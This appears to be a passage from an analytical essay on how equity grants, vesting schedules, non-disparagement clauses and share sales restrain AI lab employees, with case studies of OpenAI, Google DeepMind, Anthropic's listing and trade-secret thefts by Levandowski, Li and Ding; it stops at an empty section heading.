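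The exit agreement was even less suited to stopping rogue insiders, because people signed it as they were losing access to the company's systems. A former employee can still sell secrets or a copied file, but can no longer alter a model from inside. Nearly all former employees can talk about the company, and the non-disparagement clause prohibited them from criticizing it.

In Williamson's terms, the scheme was closer to a threat than a credible commitment. Years later, OpenAI used a line that recruits had barely noticed to get a new promise from them in exchange for pay they had already earned.

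OpenAI's best defence is that it never cancelled anyone's vested units, including, it said, those of people who had refused to sign. This suggests that it may never have intended to carry out the threat. But a threat can bind employees without being carried out, and if almost everyone signs, there are few people to punish. Cancelling units would also have risked angering current employees, who all held the same kind of equity and could expect to leave one day. News of the clause alone caused an uproar inside the company. One employee who resigned in early June told colleagues on the company's internal messaging system that his trust in the leadership had been "completely broken".

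## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, protested against contracts that ban some of them for life from criticising Google. OpenAI had backed a similar ban by putting its employees' vested equity at stake. Google appears to have relied on the contract alone, so comparing the two cases helps show how much employees' silence depends on money.

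### The clause and the protest

The Washington Post disclosed the dispute on 3 November. It had read one employee's contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The contract contained a non-disparagement clause that forbids public criticism of Google during and after employment. The clause has no end date (Spider's Web, *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania*, 2026). Staff fear that it could stop them warning the public about dangerous systems. One told the Post that people often have no other way to learn of the harms (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026).

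Nobody outside Google knows how many people the clause covers. The known cases are in Britain, where many employees accepted it as a condition of getting the job. Some seem to have forgotten or never noticed it. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) traces the protest to Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October over Google's military work. She told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life and that she had decided to ignore the ban. Colleagues then checked their contracts and found similar wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal platform, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*.

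An executive told UK staff that Google does not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. A spokesperson told the Post that the company had recently removed the ban on criticism after leaving from contracts for new hires. The spokesperson added that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns.

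Existing contracts have not changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Employees want Google to delete the clause from those too. They argue that an executive's assurance leaves them unsure what they can say in public, according to IBTimes' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

Google's two concessions apply only to people who have left. Current employees still cannot criticise the company in public, so a researcher who wants to warn people about a model would have to resign first.

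### A promise with no equity behind it

The accounts of the contract by Radar Digital, IBTimes and Wilkins do not mention employees forfeiting equity or pay for criticising Google. The full contract is not public, so it could include such a penalty.

Google also has less leverage over former staff than OpenAI had, because shares in its parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded. A former employee who forfeited their unvested shares by resigning and has sold the rest has no equity left that Google could threaten to take.

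The case therefore helps to separate two causes of silence. The first is the promise itself, which some people keep because they gave their word and others because Google could sue them for breaking it. The second is money that the company controls and can withhold without going to court. In the deterrence condition, p(H + S) ≥ G, the hostage, H, is close to zero for a former DeepMind employee. The left side is then roughly the chance that Google sues, p, multiplied by S, which is mostly the cost of a lawsuit.

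Google probably would not enforce the ban in court. It would have to prove a breach and then show how much one engineer's opinion had cost a company worth about $3.5 trillion. It could ask a judge to order the critic to stop, but the first interview would already be out. A lawsuit would also bring the engineer's warning about AI to many more people. It would create a public record that journalists can search and might bring out further stories, as Fortune (2024) pointed out in an article on broken non-disclosure agreements.

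Liguori worried about a lawsuit anyway. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, she had always been ready to lose her job over her activism, but said that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Her case is better evidence of the clause's effect than the fears of the two anonymous employees. They still work at Google, so even without the clause they might have stayed anonymous to protect their jobs and unvested shares.

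### Why an unenforced clause can still deter

One of the anonymous employees told the Post that if the clause is not enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". As a rough illustration, suppose a former engineer thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that Google will sue, and that a lawsuit would cost £500,000 in legal fees and damages. The expected loss is £10,000. That would hardly matter to someone selling model weights for £10 million, but it could easily stop someone from giving an interview, which brings in no money and mostly benefits other people. Many people would also pay far more than £10,000 to avoid a small chance of financial ruin.

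Employees also have to guess what the clause covers. Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)* quotes a 2021 investigation by the news site Insider, in which more than two-thirds of the workers who shared their agreements were not sure what they were prevented from saying. People who send their contracts to a reporter may be more worried or confused than most. But a ban on disparagement is especially hard to interpret, because almost any public remark about a safety problem could count as criticism. Employees who are unsure what the clause forbids may avoid discussing safety problems altogether.

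Google's assurance lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. New managers could change the policy, or the company could make an exception for a particularly damaging critic. English courts sometimes hold a company to an assurance that other people have relied on, but a former employee would have to make that argument after Google had sued. Deleting the clause would give staff much more certainty, and Google would lose little if it never intends to enforce it. Google may just need time to amend many individual contracts, but until it does, staff have some reason to doubt the assurance.

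The clause can deter only people who know about it, so it had not silenced the employees who first noticed it in October. They learned of the ban from someone who was openly breaking it. Others evidently knew already. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) reproduces a 21 October post by the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch, who wrote that staff were afraid to speak about AI safety and warfare because of their contracts.

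### Staff who spoke anyway

Liguori joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She objected to Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In August 2025 she returned from maternity leave and urged her team to act. When she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, a senior manager refused.

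In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. Liguori stopped working the day after the announcement by combining sick leave and holiday, she told Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She resigned on 20 October and published her letter to colleagues.

The lifetime clause applied to Liguori, and she broke it knowingly. She had already criticised Google by name that spring, while still an employee. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that she told Bloomberg the company had responded to workers' concerns by asking them to trust its leaders. None of these reports mentions legal action against her. She told Ette Media that people should distinguish perceived limits from real ones. Her experience only partly supports that advice, because Google had strong reasons not to sue someone whose case was already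 in the news, and a less prominent critic might not have the same protection.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had opposed the Pentagon deal from inside the company, published a long essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, on 15 July 2026. In it, he described months of failed attempts to stop the deal. He wrote in his newsletter, turntrout, that Google had sold AI to the military without restrictions against killer robots or mass spying. He also criticised senior colleagues by name, including Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.

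It is unclear whether Turner's contract contained the lifetime clause. The contracts in dispute are British, and a photograph with his essay shows him outside a Google office in San Francisco. If the clause did not apply to him, his openness is not evidence of how well it deters criticism.

The same uncertainty applies to Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who resigned from DeepMind and warned the public that September. Chughtai said AI progress may be outpacing alignment research, and Engels said advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*).

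Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 people at Google signed an open letter against the Pentagon deal, and that several criticised it in the press or on social media. Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind also voted by 98% to seek union recognition. Google can't easily sue or dismiss 600 people at once, so each signatory runs a smaller risk than a lone critic. However, the signatories included staff outside Britain, many of whom may never have accepted the lifetime clause.

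### What UK law protects

The Employment Rights Act 1996 overrides part of the clause because it voids any part of an agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. Radar Digital notes that the law can also protect people after they leave their jobs.

To qualify, a worker has to disclose information and reasonably believe both that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of the kinds of wrongdoing or danger listed in the Act, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a threat to someone's health or safety.

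The conditions also depend on whom the worker tells. They are least strict for reports to the employer and somewhat stricter for reports to the appropriate regulator. A worker who goes to the press must usually believe the information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and have behaved reasonably. They must normally also have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The law relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious wrongdoing.

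An engineer would have a good chance of protection for disclosing that a lab had illegally hidden a failed safety test from a regulator, but a much smaller chance for calling the lab reckless, because that is an opinion and contains little information. Moral objections to a lawful contract are less likely to be protected for the same reason. Liguori could argue that some of her statements concerned crimes or threats to life, but she also criticized Google's choices in general terms, and the Act probably does not protect all of that.

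Warnings about future AI systems are harder still to classify. The Act covers information suggesting that someone's safety is "likely" to be endangered, which tribunals have tended to read as more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% may think it urgent to warn the public and still not be protected by the Act.

A legal claim by another DeepMind engineer may test how far the protection extends. He left leaflets about Google's work for the Israeli government around the London offices, and he emailed colleagues about Google's 2025 decision to drop a promise not to pursue certain weapons and surveillance. He argues that this made him a whistleblower, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), a statement from a campaign group, says that Google dismissed him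 unlawfully. Google concluded that he had resigned, and DeepMind disputes his account. The case is about the loss of his job, not the lifetime clause, but a ruling on whether his leaflets and emails were protected disclosures could help other staff judge what they may safely say.

For now, an employee has to make that judgment before speaking. The clause may be void for one sentence of an interview and valid for the next, and a court would rule on this only after the interview was published.

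### Paid non-competes

DeepMind also uses non-compete clauses to stop departing staff from working for a rival for up to a year, according to HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave* (2025), which drew on Business Insider's interviews with former employees. Staff on projects such as Google's Gemini models often faced six months, while senior researchers could face a year, according to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*. Some spent the time on "garden leave", on full pay but unable to work elsewhere.

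Google said it uses non-competes selectively because of the sensitive nature of its work. Such clauses are enforceable in Britain if they are a reasonable way to protect a legitimate business interest, whereas California bans them. The delay makes an employee's knowledge less valuable to a rival and can also damage the employee's career. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, called the contracts an "abuse of power" and advised people not to sign them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*.

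Google has a reason to limit how many researchers it keeps idle, because it has to pay them. Keeping a researcher on £300,000 a year idle for a year costs the company £300,000, which is worthwhile only if the researcher knows something valuable. A lifetime ban on criticism costs nothing extra for each person who signs it, so Google has no similar reason to confine it to people with sensitive knowledge.

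A non-compete can keep an engineer from openly taking recent knowledge to a competitor, but it does little to stop a rogue insider from misusing a system before resigning, or from copying files and secretly passing them to a buyer while on paid garden leave.

A non-compete does not forbid criticism, but people on garden leave usually remain employees until it ends, so Google's assurance to former staff may not yet apply to them. They also depend on the company for the rest of their pay. Halfway through a year's leave, a researcher on £300,000 a year still has £150,000 to come and may prefer to wait before giving an interview.

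## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the effect of share sales

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He lost the equity because he left early, as anyone who quit at that point would have, and nobody had threatened to take anything from him.

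### What Coxon gave up and what he kept

In *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios (Mills 2026), Coxon said he had worked at Anthropic for four months and that staff there must stay for six before any equity vests. His first instalment would therefore have vested in early November, shortly before Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq.

Waiting would have let Coxon keep only a small part of the grant. On an ordinary four-year schedule, six months of work earns an eighth of the shares, and he would have had to stay until 2030 to collect the rest. He said many AI developers believe that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and someone who believes that has little reason to wait until 2030 for shares.

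Coxon thought that leaving without shares made him more believable. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. Sceptics have long suspected AI companies of advertising their products' power by talking about their dangers, and an employee with shares might profit from such publicity. Giving up the shares counters this suspicion in the way Raub's model of signalling requires, because a sincere critic loses less by it than a promoter, who would want to own the shares when the price went up.

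The answer is incomplete because Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. If frightening predictions raise the value of AI companies, he could still gain from them. But his posts attacked OpenAI by name, and OpenAI was still a private company with a great deal of control over when and how he could sell his shares. It had once threatened to bar some former staff from share sales. Criticising OpenAI may therefore have been the financially riskier part of his statement, even though the interview focused on what he had lost at Anthropic.

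Coxon's sacrifice is evidence that he was sincere, but not that Anthropic had done something wrong. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and helped people justify pressing ahead. Outsiders can't check an insider's impressions and forecast as they could check a report of a skipped safety test.

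Unvested equity may still have a strong hold on researchers despite Coxon's resignation, because anyone who had the same fears but stayed for the money goes unnoticed. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and had presumably seen their stock vest. Equity may have delayed their resignations, or they may have taken years to become alarmed. Coxon's OpenAI holding may also have made the Anthropic grant easier to give up.

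Coxon also did not have to resign to speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and kept his job. A second current employee also agreed with Coxon. But Anthropic's leaders have often said that AI could be catastrophic, so agreeing with that was fairly safe. An employee who published details of a specific safety failure might get a very different response.

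### A four-year grant, year by year

Coxon left when he had earned very little. An engineer who stays longer usually has more to lose, but the amount doesn't rise steadily. It also depends on the share price and on what other employers would pay.

Suppose an engineer joins a private lab and receives 40,000 shares, then worth $100 each. A quarter vest on her first anniversary and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. The price rises by $100 a year. Just after her second anniversary the lab holds a tender offer, and she sells 15,000 of her 20,000 vested shares at $300. Throughout, a rival would give her equity worth $1 million for each year of work. The table ignores tax.

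| Date | Share price | Unvested shares she forfeits by leaving | Her loss after taking the rival's offer | Vested shares she still holds | Cash from the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | $100 | $4m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Day before first anniversary | $200 | $8m | $5m | $0 | $0 |
| First anniversary | $200 | $6m | $3m | $2m | $0 |
| Second anniversary, before the sale | $300 | $6m | $4m | $6m | $0 |
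| Just after the sale | $300 | $6m | $4m | $1.5m | $4.5m |
| Third anniversary | $400 | $4m | $3m | $6m | $4.5m |
| Fourth anniversary | $500 | $0 | $0 | $12.5m | $4.5m |

On her first day the grant is worth $4 million, but she has not earned any of it and the rival would pay her the same for the same four years, so she would lose nothing by leaving. A year later she would lose a lot, partly because she has worked for shares that have not yet vested and partly because the lab fixed the number of shares when they were cheap. The rival would have to match today's price. If the price had instead fallen back to $100 by her second anniversary, her unvested shares would be worth $2 million, the rival would offer $2 million for the remaining two years, and the grant would give her no financial reason to stay.

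Her risk is greatest the day before the first anniversary, when the lab could dismiss her and keep all 40,000 shares, including the quarter due to vest the next day. This is an example of Williamson's problem, in which the party holding a hostage wants to seize it.

A clawback could recover only the amounts in the last two columns, and only if her contract allowed it. Just before the tender offer, those amounts total $6 million, all in shares. Just after it, the total is the same, but $4.5 million is now in her bank account, and the lab would have to sue to recover it. By her fourth anniversary, the total is $17 million and she can resign without forfeiting anything. Any hold the lab still has then depends on the wording of her contract and how long the lab is willing to litigate.

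The sale may also make her remaining shares matter less to her, because a second $5 million usually matters less to a person than the first. Once she has paid for a house, she may be more willing to risk those shares, whether to act on her conscience or to commit a crime. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused one engineer of taking its secrets after he had sold millions of dollars of its shares.

### Share sales, shorter cliffs and retention grants

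Labs have let staff sell a lot of equity. Wilson reports $14 billion in share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic over five years, including sales by early investors as well as employees. OpenAI's employees received more than $9 billion of that total in at least eight sales, with most of that $9 billion coming from the October 2025 sale. Anthropic held its first buyback in May 2025, after investors valued it at $58 billion, and arranged another sale early in 2026, after a funding round at a $350 billion valuation.

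These companies were not trying to loosen their hold on staff. Employees with large paper fortunes may owe tax on shares they can't sell, and they grow impatient. Wilson reports that, according to Javier Avalos, who runs the data firm Caplight, companies come under heavy pressure to let staff sell once they have held fully vested shares for some time. A tender offer relieves this pressure and makes the remaining equity more attractive, because staff have seen that they can sell it for cash. The sale therefore weakens the lab's hold on staff by turning some of their shares into cash, but the shares they keep bind them more strongly, at least while they expect to be invited to the next sale.

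Shorter cliffs mainly help new recruits. OpenAI cut its cliff from a year to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, a few months after xAI made a similar change. The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that OpenAI wanted new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. Without a cliff, a researcher who leaves after four months of a four-year schedule keeps a twelfth of the grant, whereas Coxon kept nothing.

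The vested twelfth is too small to change most decisions about leaving, because the other eleven-twelfths are still unvested. It is more useful as a limit on the employer, which can no longer wipe out several months of earned pay by dismissing a new employee just before the equity vests. That leaves the company with one less threat to use against a new employee who raises an awkward question.

Retention grants have the opposite effect. In the summer of 2025, Meta was trying to hire researchers from other labs, and Altman said it had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That August, OpenAI promised roughly a thousand researchers and engineers special awards, payable in instalments over two years. The Verge reported that the most sought-after people would receive several million dollars each.

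An award like this can replace a hostage lost to vesting. If the engineer in the example received another $6 million of unvested shares on her third anniversary, she would forfeit $10 million by leaving instead of $4 million, before counting any offer from a rival. But the bidding that produces such awards also makes leaving cheaper, because a rival that badly wants someone can replace what they forfeit. Competition among labs mostly weakens the hold on people who want to move to another lab. It does much less for someone who wants to publish a warning and may never work in the industry again, since no rival is offering to cover that person's loss.

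### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) lists about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding staff options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. At the offer price of $83, these shares come to an average of about $43.9 million for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees.

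That average overstates what a typical engineer would forfeit by leaving. It ignores the price option holders must pay for their shares, although Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, puts this at only $2.91 a share on average. More importantly, it includes vested awards as well as unvested ones, and early employees hold far more than recent recruits. Cameron cites an outside estimate that 600 early employees have more than $100 million each and as many as 2,800 people have more than $10 million. Even so, the sums at stake are very large, and most of the economics literature on hostages deals with much smaller ones.

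When a company lists, staff and other insiders normally agree to a lock-up, a temporary ban on selling meant to stop a rush of sales from driving down the share price. The lock-up usually lasts 180 days, and staff still can't sell unvested shares when it ends, according to *shares eligible for future sale*, the law firm Cooley's model wording for companies that plan to list.

Anthropic's terms were looser. Current and former employees, consultants, and officers other than the founders could sell up to 316 million shares from the first day of trading, capped at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists further release dates for restricted shares 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus date, subject to caps and conditions. The first batch was worth about $26 billion at the offer price, nearly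 twice what staff and early investors at both companies had sold in the previous five years.

The lock-up delays sales, but it is a weak threat because it applies to critics and loyal staff alike and ends on dates the company announced in advance. After it ends, Anthropic can't use OpenAI's quiet penalty of excluding former staff from tender offers. Anthropic also created a special class of stock for employees, but it carries only limited votes and no economic rights, so losing it would cost employees no money.

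Before the listing, Anthropic considered a tighter arrangement that would make all employees sell shares on preset schedules fixing the timing, amount and price, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Listed companies more often let most staff choose when to sell during set periods after each earnings report. A compulsory schedule would make holdings shrink at a predictable pace and stop an employee from selling everything in the week before a resignation or a theft. It is unclear whether Anthropic adopted the proposal.

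A public price can strengthen the hold of unvested shares, because an employee no longer has to guess what next year's instalment might fetch or whether anyone will ever buy it. But the price can also move sharply, so a lab that relies on equity to restrain its staff has only loose control over how strong the restraint is. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Unvested shares worth $5 million at the opening were worth a little under $4 million at the next day's close.

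### Bias without a threat

Coxon's remark about Anthropic's valuation concerns a different problem from forfeiture. Ordinary shares can influence people without any promise or threat, because shareholders gain when the company's value rises.

Suppose a safety team has to decide whether an ambiguous test result justifies delaying a new model. If the delay would lower the company's value by 1%, a team member with $5 million in shares would lose $50,000, and one with the average Anthropic award would lose about $439,000. Even though neither would be punished for recommending the delay, the potential loss might make it easier for them to believe the reassuring interpretation of the test.

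Owning shares may bias what employees sincerely believe. This is more of a worry than deliberate dishonesty, because one employee's opinion rarely moves the value of a trillion-dollar company, and a purely selfish employee would therefore have little reason to slant it. If nearly everyone who understands a system also owns a stake in its success, their errors may lean in the same direction, and few colleagues may have both the knowledge and the detachment to notice.

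Some Anthropic staff have pledged part of their equity to charity, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a person who cares about those charities still wants the shares to do well. They may even want their colleagues' shares to do well, if their colleagues support the same causes.

There is also a reasonable case for staff holding equity. Shareholders lose money if a model causes a disaster or a thief sells the weights, so equity gives staff a reason to be careful and to watch one another. I expect this to work best against harms that fall mainly on the company, such as theft.

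 It is weaker against harm to everyone else, because a shareholder can't lose more than the shares are worth, however large the damage.

Selling shares reduces the bias, but it also reduces what the employee has at stake. A lab could avoid that trade-off by deferring a fixed sum of cash. An engineer who is due $2 million in three years has the same reason to keep a promise whether the company's valuation doubles or halves, as long as the company can still pay. Labs have had good hiring and financial reasons to prefer shares, which conserve cash and let recruits share in the growth, but those reasons have little to do with keeping anyone honest.

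## Engineers who took secrets despite large rewards: Levandowski, Li and Ding

When Anthony Levandowski copied thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project in December 2015, Google still owed him more than $100 million in deferred bonuses. He later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing secrets about the computers on which Google trains its AI models, and he is appealing. xAI sued Xuechen Li in 2025, alleging that he copied its files just as he finished selling about $7 million of its shares.

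Deferred pay should deter theft for money better than it deters most other wrongdoing, because the thief's gain and the penalty are both in dollars. Judging how well it worked here requires knowing how much each engineer still stood to lose on the day he copied the secrets.

### Levandowski's bonus

Levandowski joined Google in 2007 and helped found its self-driving project, which later became Waymo. He led the project's work on lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses. He also signed three agreements to keep Google's information confidential. In 2012 he helped set up an outside lidar company without telling Google.

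Google designed Levandowski's bonus to work like shares in an independent start-up, so that it would grow with the value of the project. In a court filing quoted by Gizmodo, Uber, which later hired him, put the bonus at $157 million in two payments. Most other accounts give $120 million. The table shows Uber's figures alongside the dates in the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019).

| Date | What happened | Bonus still unpaid |
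|---|---|---|
| By September 2015 | Levandowski decided to leave and start a company | $157m |
| Autumn 2015 | He began talks with Uber | $157m |
| 11 December 2015 | He downloaded about 14,000 engineering files | $157m, of which $65m was overdue |
| 14 December 2015 | He moved the files to his own laptop | $157m |
| Late December 2015 | Google paid him $65m | $92m |
| 11 January 2016 | He downloaded an internal planning document | $92m |
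| 27 January 2016 | He resigned without notice | $92m |
| August 2016 | Google paid him $92m, and Uber completed its purchase of his new company, Otto | $0 |

He had therefore received none of the bonus when he took most of the files, but it is less clear that he could have lost all of it. Google made the second payment about seven months after he resigned, which suggests that leaving did not forfeit the money. Theft might have forfeited it, but only if the bonus terms allowed that and Google found out before paying. Google probably didn't know about the files when it paid the $92 million.

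Uber argued that Levandowski copied files because of his bonus. According to Business Insider's *Uber says its former engineer had a good reason to allegedly take*, Uber told the court that Google had shown a "grudging attitude" towards the payment and that Levandowski had reason to fear a low valuation of the project. He might have taken the files to protect his claim to the money. This is the danger of seizure that Williamson described. An employee who suspects that the company will keep a hostage has less reason to behave well to get it back, and may start preparing for a dispute.

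Uber stood to benefit from this explanation, because Waymo was suing it over the same files. The explanation also fits badly with Levandowski's plea, in which he admitted taking the planning document to benefit himself and Uber, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. But he downloaded that document in January. Prosecutors dropped the other 32 charges, including those about the engineering files he took in December, so the criminal court never decided why he took those files.

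### What Uber offered

Fortune (2017) reported that Waymo's lawyers showed the court an Uber document granting Levandowski 5.3 million restricted stock units, which they said were worth more than $250 million in January 2016. Uber replied that the award was part of its purchase of Otto that August. Either way, Uber's offer may have been larger than Levandowski's entire Google bonus.

In the deterrence condition, G is only the part of that $250 million that the files brought Levandowski. He was one of the best-known engineers in his field, and Uber might have paid him nearly as much without them. He and the prosecutors agreed that the theft of the planning document had cost Google up to $1.5 million. If the document was worth that much to him, and if theft would have forfeited the $92 million, then even a 2% chance of losing the money should have deterred him. He may have thought the chance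 was smaller than that, or never made the calculation. The 14,000 engineering files could also have been worth far more than the planning document.

Uber had promised to cover some of Levandowski's legal costs and liabilities. Such a promise can make a contractual hostage ineffective, because the employee no longer expects to bear the loss.

Levandowski could not rely on Uber's promise of legal protection or on its shares. Uber agreed to pay for Otto mostly in shares that depended on meeting technical milestones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap*. Uber fired him in May 2017 after he refused to cooperate in the Waymo case. The share deal never paid out, and Uber later abandoned the legal protection, as Fortune's *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (2020) recounts.

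### What Google recovered

Google relied mainly on private arbitration against Levandowski. Waymo claimed that he had recruited its staff for Otto while collecting more than $120 million in incentive payments, according to IoT World Today's *Ex-Google Self-Driving Car Engineer Made More Than $120 Million* (2017). In December 2019 the arbitrators ruled for Google, finding that Levandowski and a colleague, Lior Ron, had competed unfairly and broken their contracts by luring engineers away, FreightWaves reported. Gizmodo, citing a court filing, reported that the panel also found Levandowski had misused confidential information. His lawyer said the arbitration was about employees leaving for new opportunities and had nothing to do with trade secrets.

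A California judge confirmed the award in March 2020. It required Levandowski to repay the $120 million bonus, and interest and legal fees brought the total to $179 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. He filed for bankruptcy the same day. A private penalty can take no more than a person owns, and Levandowski estimated his assets at between $50 million and $100 million, Business Insider reported, so he could not have paid the award in full.

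Google's award was therefore larger than the bonus, but Google did not necessarily receive the money. Google, Uber and Levandowski later signed a *Settlement Agreement* to resolve their claims in the bankruptcy. Ron had already settled separately for $9.7 million. The court confirmed the award more than three and a half years after Google paid the last of the bonus.

The criminal penalty involved less money. In August 2020, Judge William Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution to Waymo, and called the case "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". Alsup delayed the prison term because of the pandemic, and President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he had served any of it. A pardon does not cancel a private debt, so Google's claim survived. A contractual penalty can therefore outlast a criminal one, although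 here it came too late to protect the files.

### Xuechen Li and the sale of his xAI shares

xAI alleges a much tighter sequence of events. Li joined the company on 26 February 2024, soon after finishing a doctorate at Stanford, and signed a confidentiality agreement. In June 2025 he sold $4.7 million of shares in a sale that xAI had arranged, and the cash reached him on 23 July, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*.

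On 25 July Li completed another stock sale, which brought his total to roughly $7 million. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage the same day, according to TechNadu's *Elon Musk’s xAI Files Lawsuit Against Former Engineer*. Three days later he resigned to take a job at OpenAI.

xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which the company filed a month after he left, accuses Li of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, breaking a California law on computer access, and fraud. The company says that he admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to cover his tracks, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). If xAI describes the document accurately, it is strong evidence of copying. It is still one side's description in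 a civil lawsuit, and xAI would also have to show that the files were trade secrets.

That September xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming it had used large pay offers to entice Li and another engineer to steal source code, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and again on 15 June, the second time without permission to amend. She held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Her ruling did not decide xAI's claims against Li himself.

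If the dates are right, Li's shares may have restrained him until he sold them. But people who plan to change jobs commonly cash out what they can before they give notice, whether or not they plan to take any files. The dates alone are not enough to tell whether Li waited to steal until his money was safe or copied files on impulse in his last week.

Li's case shows how quickly a share sale can weaken a company's hold on an employee. Within two months, he had turned about $7 million of shares into cash. xAI seems to have discovered the alleged copying within weeks, but by then it had already paid him.

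### Linwei Ding and nineteen months of uploads

Ding joined Google in May 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centres that train large AI models. In August 2020 he began talking to a recruiter in China, who introduced him to six companies without success, according to The Wire China, which followed his trial. In May 2022 he spoke to Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. On 21 May he converted 129 files of notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. By late July he had uploaded nearly 600.

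In June 2022, Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,000 a month. He accepted but kept his job at Google. He left Rongshu in April 2023, founded his own company, Zhisuan, and won a place in MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme for start-ups. In November, MiraclePlus signed an agreement for 7% of Zhisuan. It normally invested $300,000 for a stake of that size, which would have valued the company at about $4.3 million.

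According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets between May 2022 and April 2023. They covered Google's custom chips and the software that links thousands of those chips into a supercomputer. He downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

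The Justice Department's announcement doesn't give Ding's Google pay, so it is unclear how much unvested equity he stood to lose. If he received an ordinary four-year grant when he joined, the last of it would have vested in May 2023, a month after the main uploads ended. He may also have received later grants, and he could have sold vested shares on the stock market. He was a mid-level engineer, so his case is weaker evidence about very large rewards than Levandowski's.

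Money may not have been Ding's main aim. The salary at Rongshu was about $168,000 a year, which is modest for an experienced AI engineer in California. Prosecutors argued that he wanted a bigger career, and he seems to have wanted above all to run a company. An employer would have struggled to work out how large a hostage would outweigh that ambition.

### How Ding's prosecution ended

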